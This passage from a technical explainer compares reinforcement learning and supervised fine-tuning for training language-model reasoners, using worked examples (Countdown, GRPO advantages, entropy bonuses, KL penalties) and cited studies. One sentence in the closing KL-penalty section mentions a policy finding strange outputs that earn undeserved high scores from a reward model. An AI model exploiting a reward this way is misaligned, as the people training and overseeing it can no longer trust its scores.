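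The Countdown example from the first section, in which the model has just written an opening bracket, shows what happens. Suppose that, for this model, only 5 leads on to a correct equation. The table shows the probabilities after a single update with an advantage of 1 or −1 and a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training:

| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
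| After a reward for 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| After a penalty for 3 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| After a penalty for 7 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| After a penalty for 13 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A single reward for the correct token, 5, triples its probability. A penalty for 3, the model's wrong favourite, raises the probability of 5 only slightly and raises that of 7, another wrong token, by more. A penalty for 7 lowers the probability of 5 from 0.10 to 0.08 and raises that of 3 from 0.60 to 0.78.

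A penalty on one token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The softmax then makes the probabilities sum to one again, which can leave less likely tokens with lower probabilities than before. For a small step, penalising a token with probability $p_s$ raises the probability $p_v$ of another token only if $p_v + p_s$ is greater than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In the example that sum is 0.42, while 5 and 7 together have only 0.30, so penalising one also makes the other less likely.

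Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, call this the squeeze effect. They prove that when the penalised token is not the most likely one, the most likely one gains the most probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, what one of them loses goes mainly to the others. Penalties can eventually single out the correct token by elimination if it is among those few, but they hardly help if it is one of the 100,000 others. *ExPO* (2025) likewise concludes that penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

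Peng and colleagues also trained models on successes only, on failures only, and on both. Training on both, as ordinary GRPO does, gradually concentrated probability on the most likely token at each position. This happened faster with successes alone and more slowly with failures alone.

An algorithm could also penalise failures when a whole group fails, for example by giving each one a reward of −1 and using no baseline. On average this achieves nothing. If every token leads to failure, the model samples each token $s$ with probability $p_s$, and the expected change in the logits is

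$$-\sum_s p_s\,(e_s - p) = -(p - p) = 0$$

The penalties cancel out, leaving only random noise from the particular tokens the model happened to sample.

### At most one bit per rollout

Information theory gives another way to compare rewards with demonstrations. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. The average is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

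A pass-or-fail reward carries on average 1 bit of information at a success rate of 0.5, about 0.08 bits at 0.01 and about 0.0015 bits at 0.0001. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that $k$ rollouts contain a lot of new text, but all the information about how to do the task better is in their rewards, which carry at most $k$ bits.

A demonstration provides information at every token. A token provides 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits if the probability was 0.01. If every token in a 500-token demonstration has a probability of 0.5, the demonstration provides 500 bits. At a success rate of 0.01, it would take more than 6,000 rollouts to get that much information from rewards.

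Much of the information in a demonstration, however, concerns wording, layout and the writer's habits, which are irrelevant to the task. SFT cannot distinguish these from the reasoning. Rewards separate them over many rollouts, because the features that matter correlate with success and the rest average out. Morris and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning provides a sparser but cleaner signal.

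One experiment trained very few parameters, which left the model little room to store irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% on the GSM8K word problems. With 13 trainable parameters, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised this to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) directly measured the information stored in an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a fixed model. At equal accuracy, SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO about 57.

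The model in the experiment by Morris and colleagues starts at 76% accuracy, so many of its groups of attempts include both successes and failures. The experiment therefore shows how well rewards work when the model can already earn some. It does not show how to learn from a problem the model never solves, where every attempt gets the same reward, which is noise-free but carries no information.

### Credit assignment and rewards for format

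Even in a mixed group, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so GRPO penalises a correct first step whenever a later step goes wrong. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a model chooses the right first step in 10% of its rollouts and then finishes correctly in 20% of those. With a wrong first step it never succeeds. Its overall success rate is 2%, and training penalises the right first step in 80% of the rollouts that contain it. With a baseline of 0.02, the step gets an advantage of 0.98 when the rollout succeeds and −0.02 when it fails. This averages to 0.18, so training still favours the step on average. But estimating that average reliably takes many rollouts, and in a group of eight the right first step usually appears once or not at all.

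A small reward for correct format provides a signal when no answer is correct, but the model learns only the format from it. If five of eight rollouts earn the format reward of 0.1 from the first section and none has the correct answer, GRPO gives those five an advantage of about 0.77 and the other three about −1.29. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a format reward of 1 would give the same advantages, so making the reward small doesn't make the update smaller.

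Once all eight rollouts have the right format, their rewards are equal again and the gradient returns to zero. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives this as an example of how a policy gets stuck producing correctly formatted but incorrect results. The format reward is still useful if the model was solving problems but writing the answers in a form the verifier couldn't read.

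### Vanishing gradients

So far the difficulty has been that a group may contain no success. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that learning can be extremely slow even without this sampling problem. They considered the expected gradient, which is what a trainer would get by averaging over infinitely many rollouts. For a prompt $x$ and outputs of length $L$, they proved that

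$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x;\theta)\| \;\leq\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the parameters. When nearly all outputs earn the same reward, whether good or bad, $\sigma$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues proved the same for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

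A simple case shows how much this slows learning. Let a single number $z$ determine the success rate, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning increases $q$, whose slope with respect to $z$ is $q(1-q)$. SFT increases $\log q$, whose slope is $1-q$. At $q = 0.0001$ the slopes are about 0.0001 and 1. If $z$ changes at a rate equal to the slope, reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 units of time to reach a success rate of one half, and SFT takes about 10. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for a simplified linear model, in which the time grows with $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning but only with the logarithm of $1/\sigma$ for SFT.

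GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives a rare success more weight. This doesn't help in groups with no success, so when successes are much rarer than one per group, the expected update still shrinks in proportion to the success probability $q$.

Razin and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5-base, both now very old models, on seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning raised the reward on these prompts much less than on others. To rule out poor sampling as the cause, they also trained small networks on classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time when the correct answer started out improbable, while SFT quickly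 reached the maximum.

Some standard remedies did not help on NarrativeQA, a task of answering questions about stories. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. A higher learning rate reached 0.05 at best, while more random sampling and an entropy bonus each reached at most 0.08. A higher learning rate scales up the effect of all gradients, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing by comparison. SFT before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. On some tasks, demonstrations for as few as 1% of the prompts gave most of the benefit of SFT.

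*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an output's effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability, so giving the wrong reward to an improbable output does little harm. By the same reasoning, a policy learns little from a correct output it was unlikely to produce, even when the reward is right. Shen proves that, for a softmax policy, the gradient is at most twice the policy's total entropy over an output. A policy that always writes nearly the same thing therefore learns very slowly, even if what it writes is wrong.

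### Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and pass@k training

These results suggest making the rollouts more varied, which is difficult because successful training tends to make them less varied. Jiang and colleagues calculate the highest entropy a policy can have at a given success rate. If 1,000 outputs are reachable and 10 of them are correct, the limit is 5.3 nats at a success rate of 50% and 3.1 nats at 90%. This drop is larger when fewer outputs are correct. *F-GRPO* (2026) adds that training can raise the total probability of correct outputs while lowering the probability of those the model did not sample.

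Qu and colleagues tested several standard remedies on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem of up to 16,384 tokens each, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective, which rewards the model for spreading probability across more options. Training with this bonus and a KL penalty made about as many problems solvable as ordinary training did. Entropy also rose out of control early in training, and the model never recovered.

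The entropy bonus raises the probability of unsuitable tokens as well as promising ones. If even 1% of the probability at each position moves to tokens that ruin the output, success becomes very rare at 1,000 tokens (see the table of small errors in the previous section). Peng and colleagues show the same problem in a small tree with three steps and four choices per step, where six of the 64 paths earn a reward. Without the bonus, GRPO settled on one of the six. With it, GRPO found all six, but only 48% of its attempts succeeded because it also kept choosing paths that earn no reward.

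Shen derives an upper limit on how much reward the bonus can cost. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, outputs of length $T$, $M$ optimal outputs and a bonus of weight $\lambda$, part of this limit is

$$\lambda\,(T \log V - \log M)$$

For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 11,500 times $\lambda$ when few outputs are optimal. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the formula explains why a bonus that works in a game with a few hundred actions can fail in text. In a toy task with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

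Looser clipping is meant to strengthen the effect of rare successes. With the usual upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.00128 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Qu and colleagues increased the limit, and again entropy rose while the number of solvable problems did not.

Qu and colleagues suggest that one or a few update steps take probability away from the model's usual tokens without teaching it the whole successful solution. Words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which often begin a change of approach, may gain too much probability. Many different tokens can follow these words, so the outputs become more random, and the effect builds up over training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also note that results were very sensitive to the clipping limit.

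Another remedy is to train directly for pass@k, which rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. In theory this favours hard problems. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success rate $q$ is $k(1-q)^{k-1}$, which for $k=8$ is close to 8 on a nearly impossible problem and only 0.06 on one that the model solves half the time. But if $q$ is so low that no rollout succeeds, the model still has nothing to learn from.

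Pass@k training also weakens the signal from a rare success, because it gives failed rollouts part of the credit to keep them varied. In the version that Qu and colleagues used, with eight rollouts, one success and $k=4$, the success gets a weight of 0.50 and each failure gets 0.21, instead of the 0 it would get in ordinary training. As they increased $k$, the model solved fewer hard problems and its average reward fell.

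### Easy problems and ray interference

Easier problems produce many mixed groups, and the skills they teach might carry over to harder ones. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time. These are the results for ordinary reinforcement learning, in per cent. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition:

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
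|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone made some progress. The starting model's average success rate on them was 0.6%, and a problem with that success rate has about an even chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Many of these problems were therefore very hard for the model but not impossible, which helps explain the progress.

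Adding easy problems made the results on the hard ones worse. If all the runs had the same number of steps, the model practised each hard problem less often when training on the mixtures, which could account for part of the drop. Less practice does not easily explain why progress on the hard problems was faster at first and then levelled off. Adding still easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, led to even fewer solved hard problems. However, training on the mixtures gave clearly better results on the competition benchmarks than training on the hard problems alone, so the mixtures would be the better choice for many purposes.

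Qu and colleagues attribute the trouble on hard problems to ray interference, a term Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a cause of plateaus in reinforcement learning. It arises when one network learns several tasks from its own attempts. Tasks that already earn it rewards produce large gradients and improve first, and the resulting changes to the shared parameters can hold back the other tasks.

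The formula $q(1-q)$ from the simple case above gives a rough estimate of the imbalance. It is 0.21 for an easy problem with a 30% success rate and 0.0001 for a hard one with a 0.01% success rate, about 2,100 times smaller. If the easy problem's gradient moves a shared parameter in a direction that hurts the hard problem, the hard problem's gradient is far too small to offset it. The easy problem's gradient shrinks once the model reliably solves that problem, but by then the rollouts may have become less varied.

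To study the effect in isolation, Qu and colleagues trained the model on only two problems, one hard and one easy. They compared the effect of using an easy problem closely related to the hard one with that of using an unrelated easy problem. They judged relatedness by how similar the model's internal representations of the two problem texts were. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start.

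When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often received no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then it learned quickly. When an unrelated easy problem was added, the model soon mastered that one but took much longer to solve the hard one. The effect of adding a related problem is unclear. According to the main text of *POPE*, it sped up training slightly, but according to a figure caption, training took many more steps than on the hard problem alone.

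Two problems are enough to show that interference can happen, but not how often it does. The result also limits the previous section's calculation, in which practice on three-step problems made 20-step problems solvable, because that calculation assumed every step learned on a short problem would help on a long one. In these experiments, general practice on easier problems did not help enough to make up for the interference. Qu and colleagues instead started some attempts from part of a known solution, as a later section describes.

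### Remedies that help when some attempts succeed

Exploration remedies have done better on tasks where the model already earns some rewards. The most direct one is to sample more. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and continued training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt:

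| | Training time | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts | 123 hours | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |

The gains were small, but the larger groups did better on all three measures and took less time. With 512 rollouts per group, 62% of the samples came from mixed groups, compared with 41% with 16 rollouts. Part of the advantage came from the hardware, which generated samples about twice as fast in large batches. On some of the harder benchmarks, neither setting brought consistent gains.

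The theory in *BroRL* also explains why larger groups make updates more reliable. For a single token choice, the update from the sampled tokens always raises the total probability of correct tokens, but the effect of unsampled tokens can add to this gain or cancel it. In the Countdown example, a penalty for 7 lowered the correct token 5 because the model had sampled neither 5 nor 3, the wrong token it rated most likely. Larger groups leave fewer tokens unsampled. A token with probability 0.1 is missing from 16 samples about 19% of the time, and almost never from 512.

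Entropy bonuses have also worked for agents, models that act in an environment over many turns. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and cleaning objects. An entropy bonus raised the success rate from 73% to 78% for a 1.5B model and from 78% to 82% for a 7B model. Unlike with the hard mathematics problems, the models succeeded often enough to learn from their successes, and a limited number of actions make sense in a simulated room.

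Zhang and Zhang also found that reasoning before each action made the actions less varied. They therefore had the model act first and explain afterwards in an early stage of training, then returned to the normal order. This brought the success rates to 83% and 86%. Models also narrow their choices too early without training. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the best of 20 buttons in 50 tries, and the largest models never pressed 55% of the buttons. Reinforcement learning increased exploration, but not to the optimal level.

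Shen's more selective entropy bonus avoids some of the problems with the ordinary one in mathematics. It calculates entropy only over the model's most likely tokens and adjusts its own weight automatically during training. This helped in the toy task even with five or fewer optimal actions, and it also improved results on several mathematics benchmarks. Peng and colleagues instead change the updates. Their method shares the reward for a success among the most likely tokens and strengthens the penalty for a failure only when the sampled token was the most likely one, which avoids the squeeze effect. It raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 17.6 percentage points over the starting model and its pass@256 by 4.1, whereas GRPO tends to improve only pass@1.

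Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, go further and restrict both sampling and training to the most likely tokens. They found that when Qwen3 models solved mathematics and programming problems, practically every token was among the model's top eight choices at that position. The restriction raised GRPO's average score over six tests from 36.2% to 37.9%, although the score on one test fell slightly.

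Successful rollouts consist of likely tokens partly because the model wrote them by sampling likely tokens. The reference solutions to GSM8K are a better test of what the restriction to likely tokens excludes. For the 8B model, 99.2% of the tokens in these solutions were among the 32 most likely. If the exceptions were spread evenly, only about one in five 200-token solutions would consist entirely of top-32 tokens. Pang and colleagues report that the exceptions are mostly opening words and rare symbols, which the model could replace without changing the reasoning. Even with only eight choices per position, there are about $10^{18}$ sequences of 20 tokens.

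## Imitation first, reinforcement learning second

The remedies in the previous section helped mostly when some of the model's attempts already succeeded. Developers usually get a model to that point by fine-tuning it on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. This two-stage method, called SFT-then-RL, is the standard way to post-train reasoning models.

### The procedure step by step

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training run at Amazon. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, and gathered nine million demonstrations from 17 public datasets of mathematics, science, code, conversation and tool use. Other language models, including DeepSeek-R1, had written the responses in several of these datasets. Programs converted the demonstrations to one format, dropped those without a usable response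 and removed about 4,200 that overlapped with test problems.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the ordinary SFT loss, applied only to tokens the model would have to write. Users' questions and tool results served as context. They trained for three passes over the data, and the loss fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Scores on test problems stopped improving during the first pass, so they began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint saved about halfway through the run.

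They then needed problems of the right difficulty with checkable answers. They discarded problems that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never solved, since the reference answers might be wrong, and problems that their own model either never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each problem in a batch, and verifiers scored each rollout 1 or 0. Training then used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole output instead of each token. The trainer skipped any problem whose rollouts had an average reward of 0 or above 0.8. As the model improved, it began to solve some problems on which every rollout had failed, and those problems entered training.

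Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME. The first round of reinforcement learning did not change that score beyond the noise, but it raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 68.2% to 73.5%. A second round, on programming problems, raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 68.6% to 75.9%, but pass@8 only from 85.1% to 87.4%. Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds broad abilities, which reinforcement learning then refines.

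### How imitation avoids penalties

A model that hasn't learned the required layout spends many of its rollouts on text that a verifier can't read. Take Countdown with the format reward of 0.1 from the first section, and suppose that one of eight rollouts is correct. The table shows GRPO's advantages for a model that often breaks the format, and for the same model after SFT on well-formed solutions:

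| Rollout | Reward | Number before SFT | Advantage | Number after SFT | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1 | 2.62 | 1 | 2.65 |
| Well-formed but wrong | 0.1 | 2 | −0.15 | 7 | −0.38 |
| Malformed | 0 | 5 | −0.46 | 0 | |

Before SFT, 88% of the total penalty falls on malformed text, and penalties don't indicate what belongs there. A demonstration has the right answer tag in the right place, and SFT directly raises the probability of producing that tag there. After SFT, rewards within the group differ only because one equation is correct and the others are wrong. The wrong equations still get penalties, but the model no longer has to learn the layout from those penalties.

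Well-formed outputs also give the model more chances to succeed. Suppose 40% of its outputs are well-formed before SFT and 5% of those are correct. Its success rate is 2%, and about 15% of groups of eight outputs contain a success. If SFT makes 98% of the outputs well-formed without improving the arithmetic, the share of groups with a success rises to 33%. If the demonstrations also raise the proportion of correct equations among well-formed outputs from 5% to 25%, that share rises to 89%.

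SFT also removes most of the updates that make wrong equations more likely just because they are formatted correctly, but the model still learns nothing from a puzzle if every rollout fails.

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) measured both stages on 1,024 new Countdown puzzles. Pass@1 was 26.4% after SFT and 50.6% after reinforcement learning. When the model could call a calculator, the best run's pass@1 rose from 35.8% to 66.0%, while its pass@16 rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Puzzles vary in difficulty, and in that run 60.7% of the groups of eight attempts were all correct or all wrong. If every puzzle had a success rate of 35.8%, nearly all groups would contain both successes and failures.

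### Demonstrations that teach a way of searching

Demonstrations teach a model more than the output format. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with a reward of 0.1 for the correct format and a further 0.9 for a correct answer. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning without a preceding SFT stage got stuck at an average reward of 0.1 because the model had learned only the format.

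For Countdown, Cai and colleagues wrote a program that searches the tree of possible steps and turns the search into a demonstration. Some demonstrations went straight to the solution. Others took one or more wrong branches and returned from each to the last good step. After SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved these percentages of the test puzzles:

| Wrong branches per demonstration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
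|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |

The model had solved 0.4% before training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 63.0% when each demonstration included one wrong branch. Its base version had stayed at 0.00% on Countdown when Liu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning alone. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) also found that the base version learned very differently from the Qwen model of the same size. The puzzles and model versions were not identical, but the results suggest that demonstrations can supply search habits that pretraining did not.

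Cai and colleagues found that even fine-tuning models on failed attempts improved the later reinforcement learning on some tasks. Those attempts contained no correct answers to copy, so the benefit must have come from their layout and general approach.

### What each stage adds

*BuggyMLE* gives a recent example with a longer task, repairing machine-learning code in which an AI agent has planted bugs. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 3,100 successful repairs by larger models. They then trained it with GRPO on 40 code repositories, moving from easy repairs to hard ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Each repair column covers 22 tasks, so one task is worth 4.5 points. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software issues, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems:

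| | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | SWE-bench Lite | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 69.3 |
| After SFT | 50.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 61.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 33.0 | 71.3 |

SFT mainly taught the model to use its tools. The model stopped making syntax errors in its tool calls and began to make small edits instead of rewriting whole files. Reinforcement learning made it better at finding bugs. The final model edited most of the files that contained bugs, while the SFT model edited fewer than half. The final model also wrote far fewer throwaway test scripts.

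The SFT stage helps a strong starting model less than a weak one, because a strong model already produces enough successes for reinforcement learning to work with. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four models using reinforcement learning, with and without SFT first, on a mixture of problems with images, including geometry, science diagrams and charts. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, SFT raised the average over four mathematics tests by 7.0 percentage points for the weakest model and not at all for the strongest.

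### Why imitation alone stops short

SFT maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is only loosely related to the reward. Suppose a demonstration begins with "First" and ends with (5 × 13 + 7) ÷ 3. If the model gives "First" and the plus sign a probability of 0.5 each, both add about 0.7 to the loss, even though replacing the plus sign with a minus sign would make the answer wrong and replacing "First" with "Let's" would not.

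Imitation also teaches the model only one of several correct solutions. The equation (7 + 5 × 13) ÷ 3 is as correct as the demonstrated one, but training on the demonstration lowers the probability that the model writes 7 after the opening bracket.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model worse at hard problems. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 worked solutions. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 32.4% to 51.5%, but its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 7.3% to 1.9%. Their method gives a demonstration less weight the more often the model already solves the problem, and also trains on the model's own correct solutions. It averaged 32.3% over six mathematics tests, compared with 19.4% for plain SFT. At this model size, however, a simpler method called DFT reached 32.1% without sampling any rollouts. DFT multiplies each token's update by the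 model's probability for that token.

DFT largely ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while other methods concentrate on those tokens because they have the highest loss. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes many such weighting rules and explains why none is obviously right. A low-probability token may be a crucial reasoning step that the model has yet to learn, or it may be an arbitrary choice of wording, and its probability alone doesn't distinguish the two.

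### Forgetting and demonstrations in a foreign style

*BuggyMLE* also reports that the model's scores on SWE-bench Lite and LiveCodeBench fell after SFT, and that reinforcement learning then raised them above their original levels. This recovery depended on the training tasks. When Wu and colleagues restricted both stages to easy repairs, the final model solved 17.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 24.3% for the original model.

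Forgetting tends to be worse when the demonstrations are far from the model's own style. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical solutions from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Both sets of solutions produced similar mathematics scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 19.4% after training on the copy's solutions but only 1.1% after training on those from Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would earn about 10%, since the questions have up to ten options, so a score of 1.1% suggests that many answers were probably in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

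Developers can reduce the mismatch by having the model rewrite demonstrations in its own words, or by choosing the teacher responses to which the model already assigns the highest probability. But the most familiar demonstrations are not always the best, because they contain less that is new to the model. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, a mixture of 70% solutions from a trained copy of the model and 30% from Qwen3-14B gave better general reasoning than either source alone. Human-written solutions can be especially unfamiliar to a model, and a later section describes a case where SFT on them did harm.

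### Keeping enough variety for the second stage

Reinforcement learning needs varied rollouts, and SFT can reduce that variety by pushing the probability of each demonstrated token towards one. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid collapse of entropy during SFT. But in the paper's own measurements, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 0.15 before training to 0.31 after plain SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The finished model was therefore more varied than the original, although its entropy may have fallen at some point during SFT.

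Adding an entropy bonus to the SFT loss didn't help, because a small bonus hardly changed the entropy and a large one made some predictions almost random. Wang and colleagues instead train the model to imitate both the demonstrations and a slightly more random version of itself. This version keeps the model's ranking of tokens but spreads the probability more evenly, mainly where the model is already uncertain. Predictions of numbers and names therefore stay stable, while several words remain likely where a new line of reasoning begins.

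After reinforcement learning, this method averaged 58.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.7% for plain SFT followed by the same training. Another method, GEM, gave the model higher entropy after SFT (0.66 against 0.43) but reached only 56.2%, so the amount of entropy by itself is a poor predictor of the final score. The size of these gains also depends on how well the plain pipeline was run, which a later section examines.

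Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, change the target of SFT. Plain SFT aims to give the demonstrated token $y^*$ a probability of one. GIFT adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to the base model's logit for that token, which gives the target

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. In the example from the first section, the model gave 3, 5, 7 and 13 probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration continued with 5. With $\beta = 3$, the target gives 5 a probability of 0.69, but 3 keeps 0.21, 7 keeps 0.07 and 13 keeps 0.03. The alternatives become less likely without disappearing, and their proportions stay the same. As $\beta$ grows, the target approaches that of plain SFT.

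On Qwen2.5-7B, GIFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 59.6% on six tests, compared with 55.1% for plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, plain SFT had scored slightly higher on pass@1 but lower when the models had many attempts. The checkpoint with the best pass@1 can therefore be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. However, Zhao and colleagues trained for six passes over their 10,000 demonstrations, which may have caused plain SFT to overfit, so a shorter run might have narrowed the gap.

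Researchers do not yet agree on which modified losses prepare a model well for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found that DFT led to much worse results after reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues found it slightly better than plain SFT.

### Does SFT memorize and reinforcement learning generalize?

In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up their comparison of the two methods as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They found that models trained with SFT fitted the training problems but struggled with different ones, while models trained with reinforcement learning could apply what they had learned to different problems. The phrase became popular, but several later experiments have qualified the claim.

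Hou and colleagues point out that the usual comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is uneven. In their experiments, reinforcement learning sampled eight rollouts per problem, while SFT trained on one correct solution. They reproduced the familiar result that both methods did well in mathematics but SFT was worse at general reasoning. They then gave SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and most of the gap closed. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, SFT matched reinforcement learning, possibly because many of the steps in those attempts were right. Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and the fine-tuned models used these methods on new kinds of problems.

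Training on a mixture of this size, with 90% of the solutions from the reinforcement-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning itself. This qualifies the slogan, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the copy had to go through reinforcement learning before it could write those solutions.

In the experiments with images, Yu and colleagues found that SFT carried over to text-only problems better than GRPO did. SFT with 2,000 examples also matched reinforcement learning with 20,000. The amount, variety and style of the demonstrations seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method. The slogan is fairly accurate when a model copies one solution per problem from an unfamiliar source.

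### The KL penalty

Once reinforcement learning begins, the model can drift away from what it learned by imitation. Many trainers limit this with the KL penalty from the discussion of coverage, using the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

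In effect, each rollout incurs a penalty that grows as its probability rises above what it was under the fine-tuned model. If the new probability is 1,000 times the old one, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is only 0.07. But the penalty adds up over long outputs. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1.5 times as likely, the total is 0.81, which cancels most of a reward of 1.

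The penalty pulls the policy back towards imitated behaviour at every step. In a group where all rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, so only the penalty changes the policy. This keeps the text readable and the format intact. The penalty is most useful when the reward comes from a second model that predicts human preferences, because such a model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy may find strange outputs that get high scores they don't deserve.

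The same pull also discourages exploration, especially if SFT has left little variety in the model's outputs. Suppose reinforcement learning pushes the model to split the probability equally between the fine-tuned model's preferred token and an alternative. The KL divergence is about 0.5 if the fine-tuned model gave the alternative a probability of 0.1, but about 3.9 if it gave it 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues show that the penalty grows without limit as the fine-tuned model's probabilities collapse onto the demonstrated token. Mistakes and gaps in the demonstrations can then persist through reinforcement learning.

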